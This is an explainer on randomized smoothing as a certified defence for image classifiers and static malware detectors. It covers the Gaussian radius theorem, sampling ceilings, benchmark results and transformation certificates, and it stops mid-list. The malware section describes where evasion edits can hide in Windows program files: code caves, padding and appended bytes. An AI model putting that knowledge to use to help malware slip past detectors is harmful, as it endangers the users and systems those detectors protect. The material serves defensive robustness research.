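# Randomized smoothing for malware detection and image recognition: what transfers and what breaks

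## What is randomized smoothing, and what does its certificate promise?

Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary classifier into one whose answers come with a proof of stability. It runs the classifier on many randomly altered copies of an input and returns the most common label. The size of that label's majority determines a distance, and no change to the input smaller than that distance can alter the answer. Researchers developed the method for images, to which they add random noise, and have since adapted it to other inputs, including the program files that malware detectors examine.

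Randomized smoothing is a defense against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a classifier get them wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They used numerical optimization to search for the smallest change to an image that would make a neural network assign a different label, and they found a barely visible one for every network and image they tried. Random noise did far less damage. On images of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, optimized changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Around each image, the harmful changes occupy small regions that random sampling rarely hits but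 a directed search finds easily. The problem remains, as the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) indicates.

Most early defences made a network resist the attacks known at the time, and stronger attacks then broke them. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) notes that, months before the 2018 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, attacks had already broken six of nine defences accepted for it. Testing such a defence can show only that particular attacks failed. Certified defences, such as randomized smoothing, aim to rule out whole families of attacks, including ones nobody has invented yet.

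### Basic terms

The ordinary model that labels each randomly altered copy is the *base classifier*, written f. The *smoothed classifier*, written g, returns the label that f gives most often over the random copies. In effect, each labelled copy is a vote, and the probability of a label is its vote share. Because g needs only the labels from f, the base classifier can have any architecture or size. This was the method's main attraction from the start. As of 2019, exact methods, which analyse a network's internals to decide whether a harmful change exists, had not scaled beyond about 100,000 activations (the intermediate values a network computes), far too few for large photographs.

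A *certificate* is a proof, either certain or holding with a stated probability, that no change within a stated set alters the classifier's answer on one input. The *threat model* describes what the attacker may change, by how much and with what knowledge, and so defines that set. Smoothing certificates allow for an attacker who knows a great deal. Huang and colleagues, for example, assume an attacker with full knowledge of the models and the certification scheme and unlimited computing power, and limit only the number of edits. The *certified radius* is the size of the largest change that the certificate covers, under a stated measure of distance. Each input has its own radius, and two photographs of the same object can have very different radii.

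Two percentages summarise a smoothed classifier's performance on a test set. *Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered inputs that it classifies correctly. *Certified accuracy* at a given radius is the share that it classifies correctly and certifies at that radius or beyond. Suppose it labels 700 of 1,000 test images correctly, and 500 of those 700 have a certified radius of at least 0.5. Its clean accuracy is 70% and its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 50%. An attacker who stays within that radius cannot push accuracy on this test set below 50%, apart from a small allowance for sampling error. If the vote is too close, the classifier may *abstain* and return no label, which counts as a failure in both percentages.

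These calculations use the correct labels from the test set. Those labels aren't available when the classifier is in use, and a wrong answer can be certified just as a right one can. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) raise this point in *Position* to criticize how the method is usually presented.

### Why the vote share cannot move far

If two slightly different inputs are each copied many times and the copies are altered at random in the same way, many of the altered copies could have come from either input. Suppose the two distributions of altered copies share 80% of their probability. The base classifier gives a copy the same label whichever input it came from, so the share of copies that receive a given label can differ by at most 20 percentage points between the two inputs. If 75% of the first input's copies receive label A, at least 55% of the second's do too. Label A keeps its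 majority, so the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for both inputs.

The argument requires knowing only the base classifier's vote share on the original input, and it isn't specific to images or to one kind of noise. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes a smoothing guarantee in general terms, as a distance between probability distributions and a function that converts the vote share into the largest distance at which the prediction is guaranteed not to change. Each application then has to work out how far the distribution of noisy copies shifts when the input changes by a given amount.

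Randomized smoothing requires only that two inputs close in the chosen distance produce statistically close distributions of randomly altered copies. Huang and colleagues call the common belief that the alterations must imitate the attack a misconception. Their scheme for program files only deletes bytes, but its certificate also covers attackers who insert and replace them.

The random alterations also make inputs harder to classify. They must be strong enough that the altered copies of neighbouring inputs overlap heavily, but mild enough that the base classifier can still recognise them. If the alterations erased everything, the copies would overlap perfectly but the classifier would be useless.

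### The first version, from differential privacy

The first guarantee of this kind for large neural networks came out of research on privacy. A randomized computation on a database is *differentially private* if changing one record barely changes the distribution of its results. In symbols, for any set of possible results S and any two databases D and D′ that differ in one record,

P(result on D lies in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result on D′ lies in S) + δ,

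where ε and δ are small numbers that fix the strength of the guarantee. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records. They added noise either to the image itself or to an early layer of the network, and calibrated it so that the network's scores for the different labels satisfied the inequality for every change up to a chosen size. The average score of any label then cannot move far under such a change. It follows that the leading label keeps its lead if its average score exceeds e^(2ε) times the runner-up's average score plus (1 + e^ε) × δ.

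Lecuyer and colleagues named the method PixelDP and were the first to certify a classifier for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They also set out two uses for the certificates, both of which later work kept. An application can act only on answers with a large enough certified radius and pass the rest to a person. A developer can also compute certified accuracy on a test set, which gives a lower bound on the classifier's accuracy on that set under any attack up to a given size.

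PixelDP's bound was loose, meaning that a smoothed classifier is always more stable than the privacy inequality guarantees. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derived the exact bound for Gaussian noise without using differential privacy, and gave the method its present name.

### The Gaussian theorem

Gaussian noise changes each pixel value by an independent random number drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ (sigma). Cohen and colleagues measure the attacker's change by *L2 distance*, the square root of the sum of squared differences between corresponding values in two inputs. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, an L2 distance of 1 lets an attacker change one pixel value from 0 to 1, or 1,000 pixel values by 8/255 each.

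Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and the base classifier assigns A to at least a share p of the noisy copies of an image, with p above one half. An attacker then moves the image by an L2 distance d. The noisy copies now scatter around the moved image, so the share assigned to A may drop, and the theorem gives the lowest value that share can take.

The proof identifies the worst base classifier consistent with the known share p. The attack shifts the Gaussian distribution of noisy images without changing its spread, so the ratio of an image's probability density after the shift to its density before depends only on how far the image lies in the direction of the attack. Images ahead become more likely, and those behind become less likely. The worst classifier therefore gives label A to the images furthest behind, until they make up a share p of the original noisy copies, and label B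 to everything else. Its decision boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the attack. This classifier is the worst by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to tell which of two distributions a sample came from.

With a flat boundary, only the direction of the attack matters, and the problem shrinks to a single dimension. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse of this function, which turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations. The boundary lies Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations ahead of the original image. The attack moves the centre of the noise d/σ standard deviations towards it. The share of A under the worst classifier is now

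Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ ).

This stays above one half as long as the expression in the outer brackets is positive, which means as long as d is smaller than σ × Φ⁻¹(p). The certified radius is therefore

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

A share of 50% gives a radius of zero, 84% gives about one σ, and 97.7% gives about two. When there are more than two classes and separate bounds are available for the shares of the leading label (at least p) and the runner-up (at most q), the radius is (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). In practice, Cohen and colleagues set q to 1 − p, which gives the two-class formula again, because most of the votes that don't go to the leading label tend to go to one runner-up.

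Cohen and colleagues also proved that the bound is *tight*, meaning that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the vote share alone. For every change longer than R, some base classifier has the same vote share but a smoothed version that gives a different answer. If the base classifier is linear, R equals the true distance to the decision boundary. For other classifiers, R can be far smaller than the true distance, so a small radius does not show that an attack exists nearby. In one case they constructed, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every input, yet the certified radius can be arbitrarily close to zero.

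The theorem holds however the developer trains the base classifier, but the radii are useful only if that classifier classifies noisy images accurately, and a network trained only on clean photographs usually does not. Developers therefore usually add noise of the same strength to the training images. When Lecuyer and colleagues left the noise out of training, certified accuracy fell almost to zero. A larger sigma gives a larger radius for the same vote share, but it also hides more of the image, which lowers both vote shares and clean accuracy.

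### From the theorem to a working procedure

The true vote share of a neural network under Gaussian noise is impossible to calculate exactly. One has to estimate it from a finite number of noisy copies, and the estimate has to allow for bad luck. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues does this as follows:

1. Draw a small batch of noisy copies (100 in their experiments), run the base classifier on each, and take the most frequent label as the candidate answer.
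2. Draw a new and much larger batch (100,000 in their experiments) and count how many copies receive the candidate label.
3. Compute from this count a lower confidence bound on the true share, by a standard method for counts known as the Clopper–Pearson interval. With the failure probability set at 0.001, the bound lies at or below the true share with a probability of at least 99.9%.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the label together with the radius σ × Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

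The second batch has to be new. The top label's lead in the first batch is partly due to which copies were drawn, so a bound computed from those same copies would tend to be too high.

For example, if sigma is 0.5 and 950 of the 1,000 copies in the second batch receive the candidate label, the observed share is 0.95. The lower bound on the true share at 99.9% confidence is about 0.925, and Φ⁻¹(0.925) is about 1.44. Multiplying by 0.5 gives a certified radius of about 0.72. If the true share were known to be exactly 0.95, the radius would be 0.82, so allowing for sampling error reduces the radius by about 0.1. With 95,000 votes out of 100,000, almost all of that reduction disappears and the radius is 0.81. At this confidence level, a label needs roughly 550 votes out of 1,000 before any radius can be certified.

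With the same Gaussian noise and the same share of 0.925, the exact theorem certifies a radius of 0.72. The simple overlap argument certifies only about 0.56, because it assumes that the attacker benefits from every part of the difference between the two distributions. PixelDP's condition certifies at most about 0.22 when the average scores are 0.925 and 0.075.

Sampling also sets a ceiling. Even if every copy receives the same label, a finite number of votes can never show that the true share is 100%. After n unanimous votes the lower bound is 0.001^(1/n) at 99.9% confidence, and the radius grows very slowly with n:

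| Unanimous votes | Largest certifiable radius | The same with sigma at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50 sigma | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 2.46 sigma | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 3.20 sigma | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 3.81 sigma | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35 sigma | 2.17 |

Certifying a radius of 5 sigma would take about 24 million unanimous votes. Because the number of samples limits the radius that can be certified, published curves of certified accuracy fall gradually as the radius grows and then drop abruptly to zero. In the tables of Cohen and colleagues, classifiers with sigma at 0.5 certify nothing on ImageNet at radius 2, because 100,000 samples cannot support a radius above 1.91 even if every vote agrees.

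The 99.9% confidence level refers to the random sampling in the certification procedure. For any one input, the procedure has at most a one in a thousand chance of returning a radius within which the smoothed classifier's answer changes. This does not mean that one attack in a thousand succeeds. Over 10,000 certified inputs, we should expect no more than about ten faulty certificates.

The certificate describes the ideal smoothed classifier, with its exact vote shares, but a real system estimates those shares again each time it receives an input. To predict a label without computing a radius, Cohen and colleagues use a procedure that needs less computation. It draws a modest number of noisy copies, returns the leading label if a statistical test rules out a tie with the runner-up, and otherwise abstains. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, it abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1%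 of the time with 10,000. But an attacker who stays inside the certified radius can still push the leading label's share down to just above one half, which makes the procedure abstain on most attempts. The certificate therefore rules out a change to a different label but doesn't guarantee an answer, which matters wherever a system lets through inputs on which it abstains.

### Program files and static malware detection

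A malware detector is a classifier with two labels, benign and malicious. A *static malware detector* classifies a program from its file without running it. The alternative, dynamic analysis, runs the program in a virtual machine and records what it does. This takes much more computation, and some malware checks for a virtual machine and does nothing malicious if it finds one.

Most of the research concerns Windows programs, which use the Portable Executable format, the format of .exe and .dll files. Such a file begins with a short header inherited from the older MS-DOS system, which ends with a pointer to the main header. According to Microsoft's documentation, the main header records details such as the processor type, creation time and number of sections, and a table of the sections directly follows it. The sections hold the file's contents. The .text section usually contains the program's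 instructions, .data contains global variables, and .rsrc contains icons and other resources. When a user starts the program, Windows uses the headers to place each section in memory and set its permissions, so that, for example, the program can execute its code but not overwrite it.

In this format, the headers point to the other parts of the file, so those parts can sit in almost any order as long as the pointers are correct. The file can also contain unused space. Sections occupy whole blocks on disk and seldom fill them, which leaves padding that the running program never touches (programmers call these gaps code caves). A file can also carry extra bytes after its last section that Windows does not load as part of the program. A detector that works on the raw file reads all of these bytes along with the rest.

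The usual base classifier in this research is MalConv, a neural network that classifies programs from their raw bytes (Raff, Barker and colleagues, *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, 2017). It accepts up to 2 MB. It pads shorter files with a special symbol and cuts off the end of longer ones (*Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*, 2018). MalConv first replaces each byte with a short list of learned numbers, eight in the version that *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018) examines, because byte values have no natural order. The value 65 may be a letter in one place and part of an instruction in another, and its being numerically close to 66 tells us nothing useful. The network then applies 128 filters to the file in windows of 500 bytes and keeps only each filter's strongest response, wherever it occurs in the file. A final layer turns these 128 values into a probability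 that the file is malware, with a threshold of 0.5.

This design suits a format in which the fragment that reveals malware can be anywhere and most of an infected file may be ordinary code. Raff and colleagues trained it on 400,000 files, half of them malicious, and it reached 88.1% and 89.6% accuracy on two test sets from different sources, with benign and malicious files weighted equally. Training on about two million files raised accuracy to 94.0% and 90.9%. They also traced which regions influenced the result in a sample of files, and found that 58% to 61% of those regions were in the header.

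MalConv is small and old by current standards, with fewer than 135,000 parameters, but it remains the common reference point. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) reports that most of the attacks it covers target MalConv. A successor, MalConv2, handles files of up to 16 MB, according to *Intra-Section Code Cave Injection for Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Windows PE Malware* (2024).

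Other static detectors compute a fixed list of measurements from the file and work on those instead of the raw bytes. The measurements can include how often each byte value occurs, which readable strings the file contains and how large its sections are. The detector of this type in *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (2020) uses 2,381 measurements. The set of all such lists is the *feature space*, and the set of real files is the *problem space*. The distinction matters because an attacker has to produce an actual file, and many points in feature space don't correspond to any file that runs.

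An attacker who modifies malware to get it past a detector must keep it working. Researchers call a change to a program file that leaves the program's behaviour intact a *functionality-preserving edit*. Images have no comparable requirement, since a photograph still shows the same thing after its pixel values change slightly. One wrong byte in a header or an instruction can stop a program from running, but thousands of new bytes in the padding may not affect its behaviour, so the number of changed bytes is a poor guide to what an edit does to the program. Huang and colleagues still consider it a reasonable measure of the attacker's effort, because many published attacks repeatedly apply small local edits, and the total number of changed bytes grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. Attackers want malicious files to pass as benign and have little reason to attempt the opposite,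 so a certificate is much more useful for a malicious file than for a harmless one.

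## How well does smoothing protect image classifiers on benchmarks?

Researchers test smoothed image classifiers mainly on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5 rose from 16% with PixelDP in 2018 to 71% in 2022. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) point out in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* that undefended classifiers often have close to zero accuracy under attacks of that size. The theorem for Gaussian noise has been exact since 2019, so most of the later improvement came from base classifiers that recognise noisy images better.

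### What a radius means in pixels

A certificate at L2 radius 0.5 covers any change up to that size, whether it is spread over the whole picture or concentrated in a few values. ImageNet classifiers usually take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels, which makes 150,528 values, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An L2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over the picture moves each value by 0.5 divided by the square root of 150,528, or about 0.0013. That is a third of one grey level out of 255, too small for an ordinary image file to store. An attacker who has to save the picture in such a file could change about 16,000 of the values, roughly a tenth of them, by one level each. Alternatively, the attacker could change ten values by 40 levels each, or one channel of a single pixel by half its range.

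CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels and have only 3,072 values. An L2 change of 0.5, spread evenly, moves each value by 2.3 grey levels, so the same radius allows a much larger change per pixel than on ImageNet.

Most of the changes that these certificates cover are too small to notice. Turning a square of ten by ten pixels from black to white is already an L2 change of about 17, so stickers lie far outside the certified radii, as do most rotations. The added noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. With sigma at 0.25, the noise added to an ImageNet picture has a typical L2 length of 97, nearly 200 times the certified radius of 0.5. Cohen and colleagues suggest thinking of the noise as drowning out the small deliberate change.

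### Training base classifiers to handle noise

Cohen and colleagues trained standard 50-layer networks on ImageNet photographs with added Gaussian noise. On 500 test photographs, the best certified accuracy was 49% at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3. Random guessing would give 0.1%. The classifier that did best at radius 0.5 had a clean accuracy of 67%, and the one that did best at radius 3 had a clean accuracy of 44%.

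Salman and colleagues improved the training in 2019 with a method called SmoothAdv. They searched for the small change to each image that did the most damage to the smoothed classifier, then trained the base classifier to label noisy copies of the changed image correctly. Adversarial training like this guarantees nothing by itself, but here it only has to raise the vote shares, and the certificates hold even if the attacks used in training were weak. SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy on ImageNet to 56% at radius 0.5 and 20% at radius 3. On CIFAR-10, it raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 43% to 58%, or to 63% with extra training data. Other training methods, such as one that maximises the certified radius directly, gave broadly similar results.

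All these methods require training a classifier specially for noise. In 2020 a second group around Salman proposed *denoised smoothing*, which puts a denoiser, a network meant to remove the noise, in front of an existing classifier without changing the classifier. The denoiser and classifier together count as the base classifier, so the theorem still applies. Denoisers trained to restore the classifier's original answer worked better than those trained to restore the original pixels. Even so, certified accuracy on ImageNet was 33% at radius 0.5, well below that of a classifier trained on noisy images.

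### Diffusion models as denoisers

Much better denoisers already existed in image generators. A diffusion model generates pictures by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step, and it learns to do this from training images to which its developers have added known amounts of Gaussian noise. At a given step, the model expects a picture of the form

√α × image + √(1 − α) × noise,

where α falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise increases. Carlini and colleagues looked up the step at which (1 − α)/α equals σ², multiplied the noisy picture by √α so that it matched this form, and had the model estimate the clean picture. They then passed the estimate to an ordinary classifier. They trained neither model for the purpose.

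A single denoising step gave higher accuracy here than multiple steps, although generating a picture from scratch takes hundreds. Carlini and colleagues' explanation is that the model has all the available information about the picture at the first step, and each further step adds a little new noise that can only destroy some of it. Using a single step also saves a lot of computation, since certification repeats the whole process thousands of times.

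"(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!" combined a diffusion model of 552 million parameters with a classifier of 305 million and certified 71.1% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs at radius 0.5, 14 percentage points above the previous best. Clean accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 88.6% without smoothing. The method lost its advantage at large radii, certifying 13.1% at radius 3 compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method. Under heavy noise, a denoiser may produce a clean-looking picture that no longer resembles the original.

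The comparison also favours the newer method because its ready-made models were trained on more data than the earlier classifiers. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with a smaller classifier whose clean accuracy was 81.35%. They got a certified accuracy of 61.0% at radius 0.5, only four points above the best result before diffusion models. Much of the jump in 2022 therefore seems to have come from using a better ordinary classifier, which denoising made possible.

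### Results from 2025 and 2026

Lei and colleagues merged the denoiser and the classifier into one network. They first trained it to form similar internal representations of the same picture at neighbouring noise levels, then trained it on the labels. Their largest network certified 64.0% of 500 ImageNet photographs at radius 0.5 and 25.0% at radius 2.5. It did worse than the original diffusion result at small radii and slightly better from radius 1.5 upwards, and it needed much less computation.

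Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, kept the diffusion model and retrained the classifier. A single denoising step always estimates the noise with a small error, so the classifier receives images that differ from the clean ones it was trained on. They searched for noise that, after denoising, produced the images most likely to mislead the classifier, and trained it on those. Certified accuracy on ImageNet was 74% at radius 0.5 and 29% at radius 3.

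The table gives certified accuracy in percent. Each figure comes from the best sigma for that radius.

| Source | Base classifier | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 | ImageNet, 2.0 | ImageNet, 3.0 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Trained on noisy images | 49 | 37 | 19 | 12 | 43 | 22 |
| Salman and colleagues, 2019 | Adversarially trained | 56 | 43 | 27 | 20 | 58 | 38 |
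| Salman and colleagues, 2020 | Custom denoiser, ordinary classifier | 33 | 14 | – | – | 41 | 19 |
| Carlini and colleagues | Diffusion model, ordinary classifier | 71 | 54 | 30 | 13 | 63 | 32 |
| Lei and colleagues | One network for both tasks | 64 | 51 | 33 | – | 61 | 39 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | Diffusion model, retrained classifier | 74 | 64 | 40 | 29 | 63 | 47 |

The results in the bottom row are uncertain because Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet photographs. With that sample, a result of 74% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so it is not reliably better than 71% on 1,000 photographs. The improvement over Carlini and colleagues at radius 3 is too large to be chance, but the lead over the best earlier method, which scored 23.4%, could be. On CIFAR-10 they used 500 pictures, and the gain at radius 1 is more convincing. At radius 0.5, Carlini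 and colleagues did slightly better, scoring 65.5% on the full CIFAR-10 test set after fine-tuning their classifier on denoised pictures.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing with close to a tenth of the computation. The method treats most of the network as linear near the image, calculates roughly how noise would spread through it, and samples votes from the resulting distribution, whereas standard smoothing runs the network on thousands of noisy copies. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because the new method's confidence bound allows for chance in the sampling but not for the difference between the approximation and the real network. The paper offers a theoretical justification for the approximation, but standard smoothing needs no such approximation.

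### The choice of sigma

Each row of the table combines results from more than one classifier. Carlini and colleagues' result at radius 0.5 comes from a classifier with a clean accuracy of 82.8%, and their result at radius 2 comes from one with 60.0%. But anyone who deploys a smoothed classifier normally has to choose one sigma.

More noise enlarges an image's certified radius only if the label's vote share doesn't fall too far. If a label has 95% of the votes at a sigma of 0.5, doubling sigma enlarges the radius only if the share stays above 79%. The share stays high enough for some images, but for others the label loses its majority and the image can no longer be certified.

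Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, measured the effect with a diffusion denoiser on ImageNet. They also tested a method of their own that chooses sigma separately for each image. The figures are again percentages:

| Sigma | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
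| 0.5 or 1.0, chosen per image | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

The zero in the first row comes from the sampling ceiling, which is 1.60 for 10,000 copies at this sigma. The smaller sigma is better at every radius in the table up to 1.60.

Choosing sigma per image is difficult because the theorem compares two noise distributions with the same spread, and an attacker might move the image to a place where the system would choose a different sigma. Some earlier schemes stored a region around each certified image and fixed sigma within it, which made results depend on earlier images. Sun and colleagues instead use smoothing twice. One smoothed classifier picks sigma and certifies a radius within which that choice stays the same. Another uses that sigma to label the image and certifies a radius for the label. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the two failure probabilities add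 up.

The combined system reduces the tradeoff but doesn't eliminate it. It extends certificates to radius 2 with almost no loss of clean accuracy, though it takes about 60% more computation. Its certified accuracy is lower than that of sigma 0.5 at smaller radii and lower than that of sigma 1.0 at radius 2. It also required fine-tuning the classifier, while the two fixed-sigma systems in the table did not.

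### Why per-pixel guarantees shrink as images grow

Many attacks limit the largest change to any single value in the image, a measure called L-infinity distance. An attacker who may change all d values by up to e can reach an L2 distance of e × √d, so an L2 radius of r guarantees protection only against changes of up to r/√d per value. The value of √d is 55 for CIFAR-10 images and 388 for ImageNet images. An L2 radius of 1 therefore covers changes of 4.6 grey levels per value on CIFAR-10, but only two thirds of a level on ImageNet. Covering four levels on ImageNet would take an L2 radius of 6.1, but the largest radius that smoothing can certify with sigma at 1 and 100,000 noisy copies is 3.81.

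One might hope that another kind of noise would do better. Three groups published proofs in 2020 that largely rule this out, each under its own assumptions:

- Blum and colleagues required the guarantee to hold for every possible base classifier. To keep the per-pixel radius constant, the variance of the noise on nearly every pixel then has to grow in proportion to the number of pixels. Pixel values have a fixed range, so the noise eventually swamps the picture.
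- Kumar and colleagues assumed that the noise on each value is independent and follows the same distribution. For a given strength of noise, the certifiable per-pixel radius then shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, just as it does with Gaussian noise.
- Yang and colleagues assumed that the certificate uses only the shares of votes that the labels receive.

Converting L2 certificates this way still gives some of the best per-pixel guarantees available, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026).

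The proofs leave open how much noise a large picture can tolerate. Cohen and colleagues argue that it can tolerate more than a small one. Averaging every four-by-four block of a 224-by-224-pixel picture, for example, produces a 56-by-56 picture and cuts the standard deviation of the noise to a quarter. A classifier that can cope with a certain sigma on the small picture can therefore cope with four times as much on the large one. The variance then grows in proportion to the number of pixels, as Blum and colleagues' result requires, and the per-pixel guarantee stays the same. This works as long as the extra pixels only repeat what the small picture already contained. In practice, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) observe in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, L2 radii have been similar on small and large pictures. Researchers also tend to use the same three values of sigma (0.25, 0.5 and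 1) for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Li and colleagues get around the limit by also measuring the vote share on noisy copies drawn from a second distribution, for example one that leaves out the longest noise vectors. The standard certificate has to allow for a flat decision boundary only one or two sigma from the image, which real networks rarely have. If nearly all of the second set of copies get the right label, that boundary is impossible, because it would cut through the region they come from. The worst classifier that fits both measurements is then less harmful, so the certified radius grows.

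They prove that the radius can reach at least 0.02 × σ × √d for sufficiently large pictures. With σ at 0.5, this is about two and a half grey levels per value, however large the picture is. The proof uses modified Gaussian noise and assumes that the base classifier makes essentially no mistakes on the noisy copies with the shortest noise vectors, which make up a fixed share of all copies. Their tests suggest that a well-trained ImageNet classifier may meet this condition for a significant portion of images. If an image fails the condition, its certificate is still valid, but the radius may be smaller. In their experiments, the second measurement enlarged the certified radii on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, but they needed 200,000 to 800,000 samples to see the growth the theory predicts. Earlier attempts had used the steepness of the vote share around the image as the additional measurement,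 with little gain.

### Certificates without sampling

The main alternative to smoothing for L2 attacks is to limit how much the network's output can change when its input changes. A function has a *Lipschitz constant* K if moving the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than K × d. If a two-class network has a constant of 1 and the sign of its output gives the label, an output of 3 means that no input change shorter than 3 can alter the label. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a constant for the whole network, but for an ordinary network this product is so large that the certified radius is almost zero. Developers therefore build networks from layers whose constant is 1, often using matrices that rotate their input without stretching it.

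Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that the resulting certificate is certain and requires only one run of the network. However, the method restricts the choice of architecture and, as Cullen and colleagues note, often gives a smaller certificate.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled Lipschitz networks up to two billion parameters and found that accuracy on ImageNet was still rising at the largest size. They certified 22.4% of ImageNet images at radius 1, with a clean accuracy of 41.0%, whereas an earlier Lipschitz network certified 14.2%. A separate model, trained for a radius of 36/255, or 0.14, certified 41.2%. Smoothing remains far ahead on ImageNet, where Cohen and colleagues certified 37% at radius 1 in 2019 with a standard network and no extra data. The gap is narrower on CIFAR-10. The best Lipschitz network there had a clean accuracy of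 92.7% and certified 55.8% at radius 0.42, while Carlini and colleagues used smoothing to certify 65.5% at the larger radius of 0.5.

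## Can smoothing certify the changes that real images undergo?

The certificates so far cover only changes within a limited L2 distance. Real photographs also change when the light gets brighter, the camera tilts or loses focus, or someone puts a sticker on the object. Smoothing can certify robustness to many of these changes by using a different kind of random alteration, but the accuracy it can prove varies widely by type of change.

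### Why slight changes to a scene are large in L2 distance

L2 distance combines the changes across all pixels, so a slight change to every pixel adds up to a large one. On ImageNet, the usual benchmark radius of 0.5 doesn't cover brightening the whole picture by one grey level. Brightening it by 40% of the full range produces an L2 change of 155.

Shifting a picture changes the pixels along every edge in it. Suppose a picture is black on the left and white on the right. Moving it sideways by one pixel turns a line of 224 pixels from one colour to the other, which is an L2 change of 26. Rotation also moves edges, and blur softens all of them.

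These changes can fool ordinary classifiers. In *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020), an attacker who could choose any brightness shift of up to 40% reduced an undefended ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 18.4%. But this attacker has far fewer options than one who can alter each pixel separately, because a brightness shift, like a rotation, is described by a single number.

### Random transformations instead of random pixels

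*Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) adds noise to the transformation's parameter, such as its angle or position, instead of to the pixels. The base classifier then votes on copies of the image transformed with these random values.

The certificate is exact if the transformation *composes*, meaning that applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once with the two parameters added together. Brightness composes, since adding 0.1 to every pixel and then 0.2 is the same as adding 0.3. Suppose the smoothed classifier shifts the brightness of each copy by a random Gaussian amount with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If an attacker has already brightened the picture by b, the total shift in each copy has mean b and the same standard deviation. The attack has moved a one-dimensional Gaussian by b, as in the Gaussian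 theorem, so the certified radius is again σ × Φ⁻¹(p), now measured in brightness. With σ at 0.4, a vote share of 84.1% certifies every brightness shift of up to 0.4 in either direction. This guarantee doesn't shrink as the number of pixels grows.

Gaussian blur also composes if its strength is measured as the squared radius, so blurs of strength 9 and 16 combine into one of strength 25. Blur strength can't be negative, and Li and colleagues found that drawing it from an exponential distribution, which is also non-negative, certifies more than drawing it from a Gaussian. Shifts compose if they are in whole pixels and a mirror image fills the strip that opens up at the edge. The sampling ceiling applies here too, since 100,000 samples cannot certify more than 3.81 σ. A σ of 20 pixels therefore has a limit of 76 pixels, and it certified no ImageNet photographs against shifts of up to 100 pixels.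 A σ of 30 pixels certified 50.0% of them.

Real changes don't quite match these formulas. Li and colleagues let brightened values exceed the maximum, but an image file cuts them off at white. Bright areas then lose detail that later darkening can't restore, so the changes no longer compose exactly. When a camera turns, it also brings new scenery into the frame rather than a mirror image of the old.

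### Rotation and the interpolation error

After a rotation, the new pixel grid no longer lines up with the old one, so image software usually computes each new pixel as a weighted average of the four nearest old ones. This step, called bilinear interpolation, blurs the picture slightly. Two rotations by 15° blur it twice, so the result differs from a single rotation by 30°. Fischer and colleagues estimated this difference on ImageNet. Even after removing fine detail to reduce it, they had to allow for an L2 distance of 1.35 to cover about 99% of images.

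A certificate for rotation has to put a limit on this error. To certify a range such as −30° to 30°, TSS proceeds as follows:

1. Rotate the original image to many evenly spaced angles (556 in one CIFAR-10 setting).
2. Certify each rotated image with ordinary Gaussian pixel noise, which gives an L2 radius around it.
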